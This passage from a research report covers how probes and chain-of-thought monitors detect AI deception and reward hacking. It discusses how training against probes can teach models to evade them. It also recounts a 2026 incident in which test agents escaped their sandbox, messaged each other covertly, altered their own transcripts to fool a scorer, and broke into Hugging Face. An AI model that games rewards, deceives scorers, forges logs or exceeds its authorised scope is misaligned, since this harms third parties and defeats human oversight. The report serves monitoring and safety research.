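The 21-day process of inspection, confirmation and decision in the earlier example would finish before the next release in the first two gaps, on the day of the release in the third, and long after it in the fourth.

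This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a new release does not always replace the last one. Sonnet 5.5 came six days after Opus 5.5 but belongs to a different line. Within a line, Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5. A finding about one model can therefore stay relevant for two or three months. The 28-day average measures how often the same interpretability team receives another model to check.

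The deadline may come before the release date, because the developer may already be running agents internally by then. The developer can gain time by starting on earlier checkpoints, but then it has to show that the findings still hold for the final model.

Refitting a probe takes little of this time. Many probes need only a few hundred labelled examples. The FIBS training set is much larger, with about 153,000 transcripts, but Hollinsworth and colleagues can reuse its labels for every model. Suppose each transcript has 1,000 tokens and the model uses 17 billion parameters per token, as Qwen3.5-397B does. With about two operations per parameter for each token, collecting the activations takes

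153,000 × 1,000 × 17 billion × 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about three and a half hours. Testing the refitted probe on agents may take longer, because the new model has to generate its own sessions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 3,140 sessions in BashArena and 700 in SHADE-Arena.

The other methods are slower, but none of the studies above reports how long it takes to train a sparse autoencoder on a frontier model. The closest figure is for a natural language autoencoder on the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, where reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 processors. A frontier company can afford far more processors, so the bigger constraint may be the time people need to label each new dictionary.

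Even when the replacement network is ready, labour limits how many circuits an analyst can trace. At three hours per prompt, an analyst who worked 160 hours between releases could trace about 53 short prompts. If a quarter of the traces gave a satisfying account, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, the analyst could explain the model's behaviour on about 13 prompts per release.

| Method | Work needed after an update | Can it keep up with a release every 28 days? |
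|---|---|---|
| Probe | Test it, reset the threshold, realign or refit if necessary | Yes, on every version |
| Persona vectors and trait monitors | Measure movement at each checkpoint, refit for a new model or training method | Yes, once fitted |
| Sparse autoencoder | Check reconstruction and important labels, retrain if they fail | Existing one probably, new one on selected versions |
| Natural language autoencoder or crosscoder | Train on the new version or on the pair of versions | On selected versions |
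| Circuit tracing | Train a replacement network, then trace prompts by hand | Only for a few questions about selected versions |
| Full audit | Repeat the investigation | A short one on each version, a thorough one on selected versions |

The answers for the slower methods are estimates, because no developer has published a schedule detailed enough to check them against. Audits vary most, from Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview to the 240 person-hours the UK team spent looking for sandbagging in five models.

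### What to recheck after each update

Quantization calls for the least retesting, but Duan still recommends spot checks because a few probes lost accuracy. After any fine-tuning, he recommends retesting every probe by default. If there isn't time to test them all at once, a developer can start with those most likely to fail. Duan's formula for predicting failures used only information available before the update. When only 30% of cases could be checked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simple averages did.

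The test should run the old probe, unchanged, on the new version of the model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this design to measure "probe drift". It keeps only probes with a training AUROC of at least 0.95, confirms that they generalize on the original model, and then scores the same probes on each fine-tuned model. When a probe is used as an alarm, the important results are its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

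Those results are reliable only if the test includes enough examples. If a probe catches 73% of 50 known lies, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a ten-point fall could go unnoticed. With 500 lies, the standard error is about 2 points. Lies that contradict the conversation can come from an existing collection, but lies about a model's hidden goal need new labels, and perhaps a new model organism, because a different version of the model may not hold the same beliefs.

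The developer should also reset the probe's threshold using recent harmless work and compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. Tsatsos found that his probes beat such a classifier by at least 0.15 AUROC on prompts that used alarming words in both classes, but by as little as 0.03 on another set. If the probe no longer outperforms the text classifier, it is not worth maintaining.

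When a probe fails, the easiest repair to try is mapping the new activations back to the old ones. But because the map comes from ordinary prompts, it may discard what is new about the updated model, including a new way of deceiving. Duan's experiments did not test for this weakness. If the repaired probe passes the old test, that shows only that it still detects what it used to detect.

A detector has to be rebuilt for each new base model. Anthropic's researchers reported that their sleeper-agent directions carried over between models with different hidden behaviours when those models shared a base model, but not between different base models.

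To look for faults that no existing probe covers, the developer can rank features by how much they changed and have someone read the top 100. If these include a feature for something like a toxic persona, that version is a good candidate for circuit tracing or a full audit. The developer should compare the new version with an older, well-studied one as well as its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, every check could miss a fault that grew a little with each release or was present before monitoring began.

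## Probes for reward hacking, as alarms and as training signals

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is a more realistic target for early warning than deception in general. Reliable labels are easier to get because models often cheat on graded tasks, and researchers can usually confirm the cheating by checking a log of the model's actions or rerunning the tests.

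Some models also hide the shortcut. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two open models trained on programming tasks with loopholes. GPT-OSS 120b usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before using a loophole, but Kimi K2.5 did not. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe models that learned to follow hints, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and wrote reasoning that justified the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would catch GPT-OSS 120b far more easily than the other models.

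### Goodfire's probes on open models

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on tasks from three common agent benchmarks. Its examples include copying a solution from memory against instructions, recognising a test, and reasoning about the test's hidden checks. If either of the last two counts as reward hacking by itself, the rates include suspicious thinking as well as cheating.

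The researchers built their probe from the difference in average activations between simple synthetic programming examples with and without cheating. To find out what this direction represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that secretly stored information it would need later to pass its task.

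Neither text is a programming exercise, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure. But like a deception feature, it could raise false alarms when a model is only reading about gaming.

According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed and worked well on data outside their training set. The company suggests using them to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to find broken or impossible tasks that teach models to cheat. Finding bad tasks should be easier, because a developer can look at alarms from many attempts at the same task and tolerate some mistakes by the probes.

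Probes also need less computation than a second model used as a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) estimates that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of running the system.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It rents its interpretability tools to AI developers and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Results from other groups are therefore especially useful.

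### How early the signal appears

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested ways to detect reward hacking in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two copies' activations apart. They tested the classifiers on further copies whose training data contained 5% to 90% reward hacking.

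On these mixed copies, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The scores are encouraging, but the classifiers may partly detect how a copy was trained rather than whether a particular answer cheats.

The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon it appeared late when the training data contained little reward hacking, and was more evenly spread when the data contained a lot. An alarm based only on the start of the reasoning would work well for Llama but badly for Qwen. The F1 scores were calculated from probe scores averaged over a whole answer or chain of thought, so they do not show how accurate an earlier alarm would be. The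 longest chains of thought tested had 512 tokens, far fewer than a long agent session.

A warning could also come earlier in training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a model's ability to judge whether its work is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and reason about the gap between the two. Their score for this ability predicted when reward hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while the visible rate of hacking was still low. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues mostly lacked this kind of lead time. Removing the related directions from the model's activations reduced the hacking, which suggests that these directions contribute to it.

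Probes are less useful when the cheating is obvious. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe with a nearly perfect AUROC that added almost nothing to checking the answers, because the model had copied a value from its prompt. Reward hacking is a good test of probes because it can be checked, but those checks can also make the probes unnecessary. Probes would help most with cheating that nobody has written a check for, but their accuracy is harder to measure there.

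A reward-hacking alarm may also be a poor guide to a model's other behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Beigi and colleagues, however, found that their score tracked misalignment outside the training tasks, so the link between reward hacking and other misbehaviour may depend on the model and its training.

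### Maths puzzles with a forbidden answer file

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire went beyond detection and used a probe's output as part of the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the exact target was in a separate file that the model was told not to open.

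A correct solution on attempt n earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. Failure earned nothing. The model could earn the full reward by reading the forbidden file, but it could also earn it honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

With ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to 100% within ten weight updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A developer who inspected the model once a week could have missed the entire change.

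The researchers then scored each run by its strongest probe reading. They compared this reading with those from the other runs in a group of 32, measured the difference in standard deviations, and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward. For example, a run that opened the file and succeeded at once might be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, while an honest run that needed two attempts might be 0.5 below it:

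peeking run: 1.0 − (0.4 × 1.5) = 0.4

honest run: 0.9 − (0.4 × −0.5) = 1.1

The honest run now earns more. The penalty shrinks when the rewards within a group become more similar than they were at the start. It would vanish if every run in a group peeked and earned full marks, so this method has to take effect before cheating becomes universal.

In the experiment, peeking almost stopped within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98% by the end. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Removing the peeking runs from the training data worked in only one of three repetitions.

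The change carried over to chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles. After ordinary training on the maths puzzles, it opened the file in 99%, and after training with the probe penalty, in at most 0.4%.

These results are impressive for such a small addition to the reward, but the researchers did not report the effect of simply deducting points for opening the named file, which is easy to detect from the log. The results show that an internal signal can discourage cheating, but not that it works better than a direct penalty where one is available.

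It is also unclear whether the method works on the most capable models. Booth reports that the researchers had tested it only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The largest model in the paper, used in a separate experiment on flattery, had 32 billion parameters. Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but Fel and colleagues describe results at frontier scale as an open question.

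### Two explanations for a quiet alarm

Models can be trained to evade activation monitors, so if a developer penalizes a model for setting off a probe, the model may stop reward hacking or may only learn to do it without being detected by the probe.

Suppose 20% of a model's runs involve cheating, and a probe flags 90% of those and 1% of honest runs. It raises an alarm on 18.8% of all runs. After training against the probe, the rate falls to 1%. This could be because the cheating has stopped, leaving only false alarms. It could also be because the model cheats as often as before but the probe now flags only 1% of the cheating:

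cheating stopped: 0 + (1.00 × 0.01) = 1%

probe stopped working: (0.20 × 0.01) + (0.80 × 0.01) = 1%

The alarm rate is the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence. In the maths puzzles, the log showed that the model had stopped opening the file, but no such log exists for an unspoken intention to deceive.

Fel and colleagues checked what had happened to the probe by comparing three versions of their method. In the first, training could change the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score. In the second, the score affected only the reward for each run. In the third, the probe used the activations of a separate model that read each run and was kept fixed during training.

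All three versions nearly eliminated peeking. The original probe's balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could act directly on the score, but was between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other two versions. A newly fitted probe reached at least 0.97 in every case.

The new probe's accuracy doesn't establish whether it would recognise a new kind of cheating by the trained model, because the researchers tested it by having the trained model read the original model's runs. The result shows that the trained model still represented the difference between permitted and forbidden actions in those runs. Fitting the new probe also required labelled examples of cheating, which are much harder to obtain for strategic deception.

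### Penalties that mostly failed

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a less favourable result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They repeated every experiment ten times. In their programming tasks, most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the penalty for it came from a probe or from a language model that judged the answers.

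The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. To find out why, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly changing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. A model can learn a real monitor's mistakes because they follow patterns, unlike random ones. A developer choosing a probe for training may therefore gain more from making it robust than from raising its accuracy on a fixed test.

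The penalty also has to make the expected reward for cheating lower than for honest work. Wong and colleagues calculated that, with the 90% accurate simulated monitor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though only around 35% of honest attempts succeeded. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor.

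Wong and colleagues also found that an ordinary penalty on the reward could make the probe less reliable, even when training did not act on the probe's score directly. Fel and colleagues had found that this kind of penalty left their probe largely reliable. The difference may lie partly in the tasks. The model could easily get full marks honestly on Fel and colleagues' maths puzzles, so it had little to gain from continuing to cheat once the penalty applied. Wong and colleagues used harder programming problems, and found that including easier ones reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor.

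Some of their results were positive. More careful designs in two other settings, medical advice and biography writing, brought reward hacking back to its level before training in some cases. A probe built from three earlier training runs also prevented cheating from taking over when the researchers repeated those runs. On runs with new random settings, the probe still suppressed cheating but became less reliable as training went on, so a low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee that the probe still works well.

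### Why some researchers would keep detectors out

The strongest argument against training a model on a detector's readings is that they then no longer count as independent evidence. The absence of an alarm normally gives some reason to think that a model is behaving well, but after such training it may only mean that the model has learned not to trigger the alarm. Booth writes that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

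Their concern draws on earlier experience with chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, to keep it useful for monitoring.

Wong and colleagues also worry that when training changes a model's internal representations, interpretability tools other than the probe may stop working without any sign of it in the model's answers. An audit with a different tool could therefore miss the fault too.

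Siegel and Turpin instead trained models to admit when a hint had influenced their answers, then rewarded them in further training for following such hints. The models still learned to exploit the hints, but almost always said so. This approach keeps cheating detectable without preventing it, which is reasonable in testing but would be less attractive for an agent that can do damage.

### Why others would train with them

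A model still changes during training when the detector is left out. In the maths puzzles, ordinary rewards taught the model to cheat every time. Fel and colleagues add that other common training practices can weaken monitoring, so developers already face this risk even if they never reward a model for its activations.

Internal signals may also help prevent faults that developers cannot find in the training data. In the flattery experiment, training on pairs of better and worse answers made a model more willing to abandon correct answers when users objected. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training answers to be sycophantic, and filtering the data barely helped. Penalizing the model's reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy prevented the increase and kept most of the training's benefits. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted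 probe still separated the examples perfectly.

Earlier in the year, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reported a similar outcome. Goodfire used probes to reduce invented facts, and the probes still worked as monitors afterward. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire take the danger seriously and agree that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. They disagree with the critics mainly about whether developers can measure and control the damage.

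*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* takes a position between the two. Detectors that withstand training pressure could help produce honest models as well as check them, but FAR.AI concludes that "the research is not there yet".

### Safeguards and held-out detectors

As their main safeguard, Fel and colleagues read the score from a separate, unchanged model, so training cannot alter the activations being scored. This version also did best on the chess puzzles, with 71% solved honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for the others. But the separate model receives only what the trained model wrote and did, so this method cannot directly access the trained model's unspoken reasoning.

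A model can also exploit an unchanged detector. In an experiment on harmful requests, this kind of training reduced a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. After longer training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the detector scored as harmless. Developers therefore need to test behaviour separately, and a short experiment may make the method look safer than it would be in a long run.

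To describe how much monitoring survives, Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | Detector after training | What it shows if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing alarm still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | The model still represents the concept in a simple form |
| 3 | A more complex probe on the same layer | The information remains, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
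| 4 | A probe on another layer | The information is available elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | The behaviour is visible from outside |

A developer that relies on an alarm daily needs a probe that succeeds at level 1. Success at level 2 or 3 shows that a repair is possible, but someone must first notice that the old probe has failed and collect new examples.

Critics of such training can accept some of it if the developer also keeps held-out detectors, whose readings never affect the reward. A held-out detector has to differ substantially from the one used in training. In the experiment on harmful requests, training directly against a probe at layer 19 also weakened the original probes from about layer 6 onwards, so a second probe a few layers away would have given little protection. A behavioural test or a detector based on another method would be more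 independent.

Even a held-out detector loses some of its value each time a developer acts on what it detects. Anthropic never rewarded or penalized Mythos Preview for its feature activations, but it used the findings to change the training. Fel and colleagues point out that adjusting rewards or settings in response to observed cheating also puts indirect pressure on monitoring.

Repeated selection has a similar effect. Suppose a held-out detector catches 90% of faulty models and a developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If every model is faulty and the detector's misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that one passes within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To avoid this, the developer could reserve one detector for the final candidate. If that detector raised an alarm, the developer could hold the model back, but if they used the result to guide more training, they would need a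 new detector for the next final check.

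## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what monitoring could have shown

Reward hacking also led to a real break-in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

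Each exercise gave an agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some of the 898 exercises were probably impossible, as 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other notes in a shared service that supplied software packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

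The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret strings. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that this was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

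This fits the definition of strategic deception, since the agents tried to pass by making a scorer believe something false. They also planned it in writing. One considered making a transcript log with a "sanitized fake trajectory". But METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

### A timeline of possible warnings

Times in the table are counted back from 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production system. All times are UTC.

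| Date | What happened | Response at the time | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message to other agents | None reported | 60 days |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | A team notices messages and forbidden internet access around this time, but OpenAI reports no action | 45 days |
| 27 June | A security tool detects unusual network activity | Staff trace it to the exercises and advise that the run need not stop | 2 weeks |
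| 5 July | The package service has failed under the agents' traffic | Staff find that agents had gained administrator access, rebuild the service and restart the exercises on 7 July | 5 days |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | None | 77 hours |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents set up a new message board | None | 61 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in another company's customer environment | None | 44 hours |
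| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | None | 19 hours |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, and was about an attack on its own systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents the following day, when credentials found in its investigation matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

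Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes early signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In three cases, staff had the information. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. The staff who responded on 5 July treated the compromise as a security flaw. They closed the route the agents had used but restarted the exercises with the impossible tasks still included, and agents found another route within a day.

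The training records also contained warnings. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training runs that had contributed to the internal model. It found that agents had increasingly explored parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to open it, copied it and earned the reward.

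OpenAI could have measured these trends while the model was training. It already monitored chains of thought, but had focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than research runs.

### Would a monitor have given a day's notice?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timeline is consistent with this claim. To give that much notice, the monitor would have had to raise the alarm before 04:38 on 10 July, when agents had already been using the new message board for 36 hours.

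The agents had also been frank about what they were doing. One called the board a "covert mailbox among agents". Another reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. Even a monitor with a 50% chance of missing each agent would probably have caught several, unless it missed them all for the same reason.

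But OpenAI gives no data for its claim, such as the time of the first alert or the number of false alarms. It ran a different safeguard, which reviews an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, on some of the transcripts. That safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested, but this result does not show when the chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted anyone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not include checking the report's claims.

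False alarms matter because all the agents were supposed to be hacking something, and a monitor had to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on the surrounding systems. Suppose 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, or 200. On the main board, 76 agents had posted within six hours. If the monitor caught half of those, or 38, about one alarm in six would be real. That share is much higher than in the earlier example with ten deceptive steps in a million, because so many agents misbehaved at once.

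OpenAI also tuned its methods after the event, and it acknowledges that hindsight made its later reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would run a pre-July version of the monitor on the same transcripts, mixed with transcripts from ordinary hacking exercises.

A day's notice of the Hugging Face breach might have been too late to prevent other breaches. The agents ran code in another company's customer environment, hosted by the cloud provider Modal, at 08:30 on 9 July. An alert at 04:00 the next morning would have matched OpenAI's claim but come more than 19 hours after that breach. The monitor would have had to react to the message board or the internet access on 8 July to prevent both breaches.

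The response has to be quick too. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. At that speed, an alert on the first message would have stopped the run about 15 hours before the intrusion at Modal. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, but the staff who investigated it let the run continue. So the new rule about pausing may matter as much as the new monitor.

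OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and is putting much more computing power into monitoring written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is also watching more closely which tools its agents use and how.

### What METR could check, and the altered transcripts

METR's account is the best independent evidence about the agents, but it has important limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from their report. METR states that the removed material was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

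OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not question it or rerun it in slightly different situations to find out what had caused its behaviour. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading answers in the analysis.

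On its second visit, METR had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a nearly complete set, and METR learned from it that agents had succeeded in altering their own transcripts.

The agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command and result while the computer ran something else. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it noticed were small tests, such as replacing the word "REAL" in a command's output with "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, since METR knew of at least one case its search had missed, and a more skilful alteration would be harder to spot. Agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but METR found no case where they succeeded.

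OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found the altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guessed that a real scorer would have used similar transcripts. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do.

METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their chains of thought, even though they were trying to hide evidence from a scorer that might have read their reasoning too. In the altered transcripts, the reasoning was therefore a more reliable record than the commands. An agent would write that it was testing a fake output, then run a command that looked harmless. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't manipulate their reasoning. One possibility it suggests is that training had made them unconcerned about scorers reading it, because OpenAI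 tries not to train on it.

### Nobody seems to have read the model's internals

Neither report mentions activations or interpretability. James Henry, who builds probes, points this out in a blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), and writes that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it.

OpenAI may have done white-box analysis without publishing it, and it removed some details about the main model's training from METR's report. But it told METR that after the incident even its own researchers could not use that model. It also describes its reviews of reasoning and actions in detail, and would have had little reason to leave out a successful white-box analysis.

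Investigators could still examine the model's activations during the attack, even if no one saved them at the time, because running the same model over a stored transcript reproduces them closely. OpenAI has moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage. Some moments could not be examined because the transcripts have gaps, but METR estimates that its set covers a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

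Henry suggests that outsiders without access to a closed model run a smaller open model on the same text and read the smaller model's activations. This could flag passages about concealment. It would not reveal information that the closed model represented internally but left out of the text, and finding that information is the main reason to look inside the closed model.

A probe would probably have added little during the attack. The agents were already writing down what they planned to do, and an alarm from a probe would have gone to the same staff who let the run continue in June. Henry accepts that his probes detect a concept rather than an intention. In a hacking exercise, a probe for security exploits would also have been active during legitimate work.

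The plan was also spread across many agents. The agent that started the main message board sent its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed work on to others. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour found that 25 did so partly because another agent had assigned them work. METR did not have time to check these classifications. If they are right, a detector of deceptive planning might have shown some attackers only following instructions, because the plan was on the message board rather than in their activations.

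White-box methods could contribute more after the event. Researchers who build lie detectors lack examples of deception that nobody planted, and OpenAI now has many in which the agents stated their aims in writing. It could test whether a probe distinguishes the moments when agents altered their transcripts from ordinary commands in the same exercises. Removing the written reasoning before recording the activations would reduce the risk that the probe only detects talk about faking. The main model is unavailable, but METR's largest set of transcripts included 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI still offers to customers.

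### What internals can add after an incident

Anthropic has examined the internals of its own models after they took unauthorised actions, as in the coding sessions with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In the session with the leaked answer, feature activity suggested that the model found the answer by accident and only then hid that it had seen it. The transcript alone could not show whether the leak was deliberate.

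That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the sparse autoencoder may have had no feature for an intention to find the answer. The evidence for the cover-up is stronger, because the model's written reasoning supports it.

After a break-in, investigators would also want to know whether the model believed its target was real. Attacking a real company while believing it is simulated is a dangerous mistake, but it is a different problem from continuing an attack while knowing that it harms a real company.

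In the Hugging Face case, one agent described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and another noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the assigned server. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. This is good evidence that some agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. It is weaker evidence about what all 700 agents believed, because an agent can recognise that an action is forbidden and still suspect that the whole situation is a test.

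Reading the agents' internals could help show whether they believed the target was real. Investigators could compare the agents' activations during the attack with activations from known simulations and from ordinary work on real systems. If a direction representing "this is a test" was as active during the attack as in the simulations, that would suggest that the agents doubted the target was real. To find out whether this doubt contributed to the attack, researchers would need to rerun the agents while steering them away from the idea of a test. If the agents stopped where they had originally continued, the belief that nothing was at stake probably contributed to the attack, and if they still continued, it probably did not.

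Even then, the answer would be uncertain, because a direction that changes a model's behaviour may still be a poor detector of whether the model suspects a test. An investigator could reasonably report that the model probably treated its target as real, but could not cite its internals as proof.

### How long written reasoning will remain usable

The July agents wrote down what they were doing, but later models may not, since GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is already less informative for monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This could affect similar incidents, because a model from Astra's family has already been involved in one. On 19 July, agents running another internal model from that family regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service using material the earlier agents had left behind.

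A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reaches an answer. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which models received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may understate how much the reasoning revealed. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

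In a newer result, a monitor did worse when it could also read the model's reasoning. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

OpenAI's system card, which reports the result, does not explain the difference or give the number of records. The monitored model may have written persuasive justifications that the monitor accepted. Having much more text to read may also have distracted the monitor from the actions. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. This simulation cannot show whether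 a monitor from another company would have done better.

Chains of thought are still worth monitoring despite this result. Exame also describes experiments presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which reading them exposed problems that a monitor reading only actions had missed. The July transcripts are a practical example, because agents forged some of the recorded output while describing the forgery in their reasoning.

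A developer could therefore run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. In the simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations. If the two runs' misses were unrelated, it would have missed about 10% (0.19 × 0.51). It would produce more false alarms, but the published result doesn't include a false alarm rate.

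Monitors of written reasoning need retesting with each new model, just as probes do. A monitor that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in July may miss more on its successors. The published results cover too few models to predict when written reasoning will stop being useful for monitoring. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI found that six of its models still wrote down their suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation. These rates exclude any suspicions the models did not write down.

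The decline is a reason to prepare white-box monitors now, while researchers can still use models' stated intentions to label examples of deception. In July 2026, OpenAI could have been warned without a white-box method, because it had alerts that it did not act on and written plans that no monitor was reading. If a model hides its reasoning, the same monitoring system could run and still produce no alerts.

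## What developers do with a warning

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In June 2026, two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to the hacking exercises and let the run continue. Their options ranged from reading more transcripts to stopping the model, and the consequences of being wrong would have been very different for each.

### Seven responses and their costs

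| Response | Evidence it reasonably needs | Cost of a false alarm |
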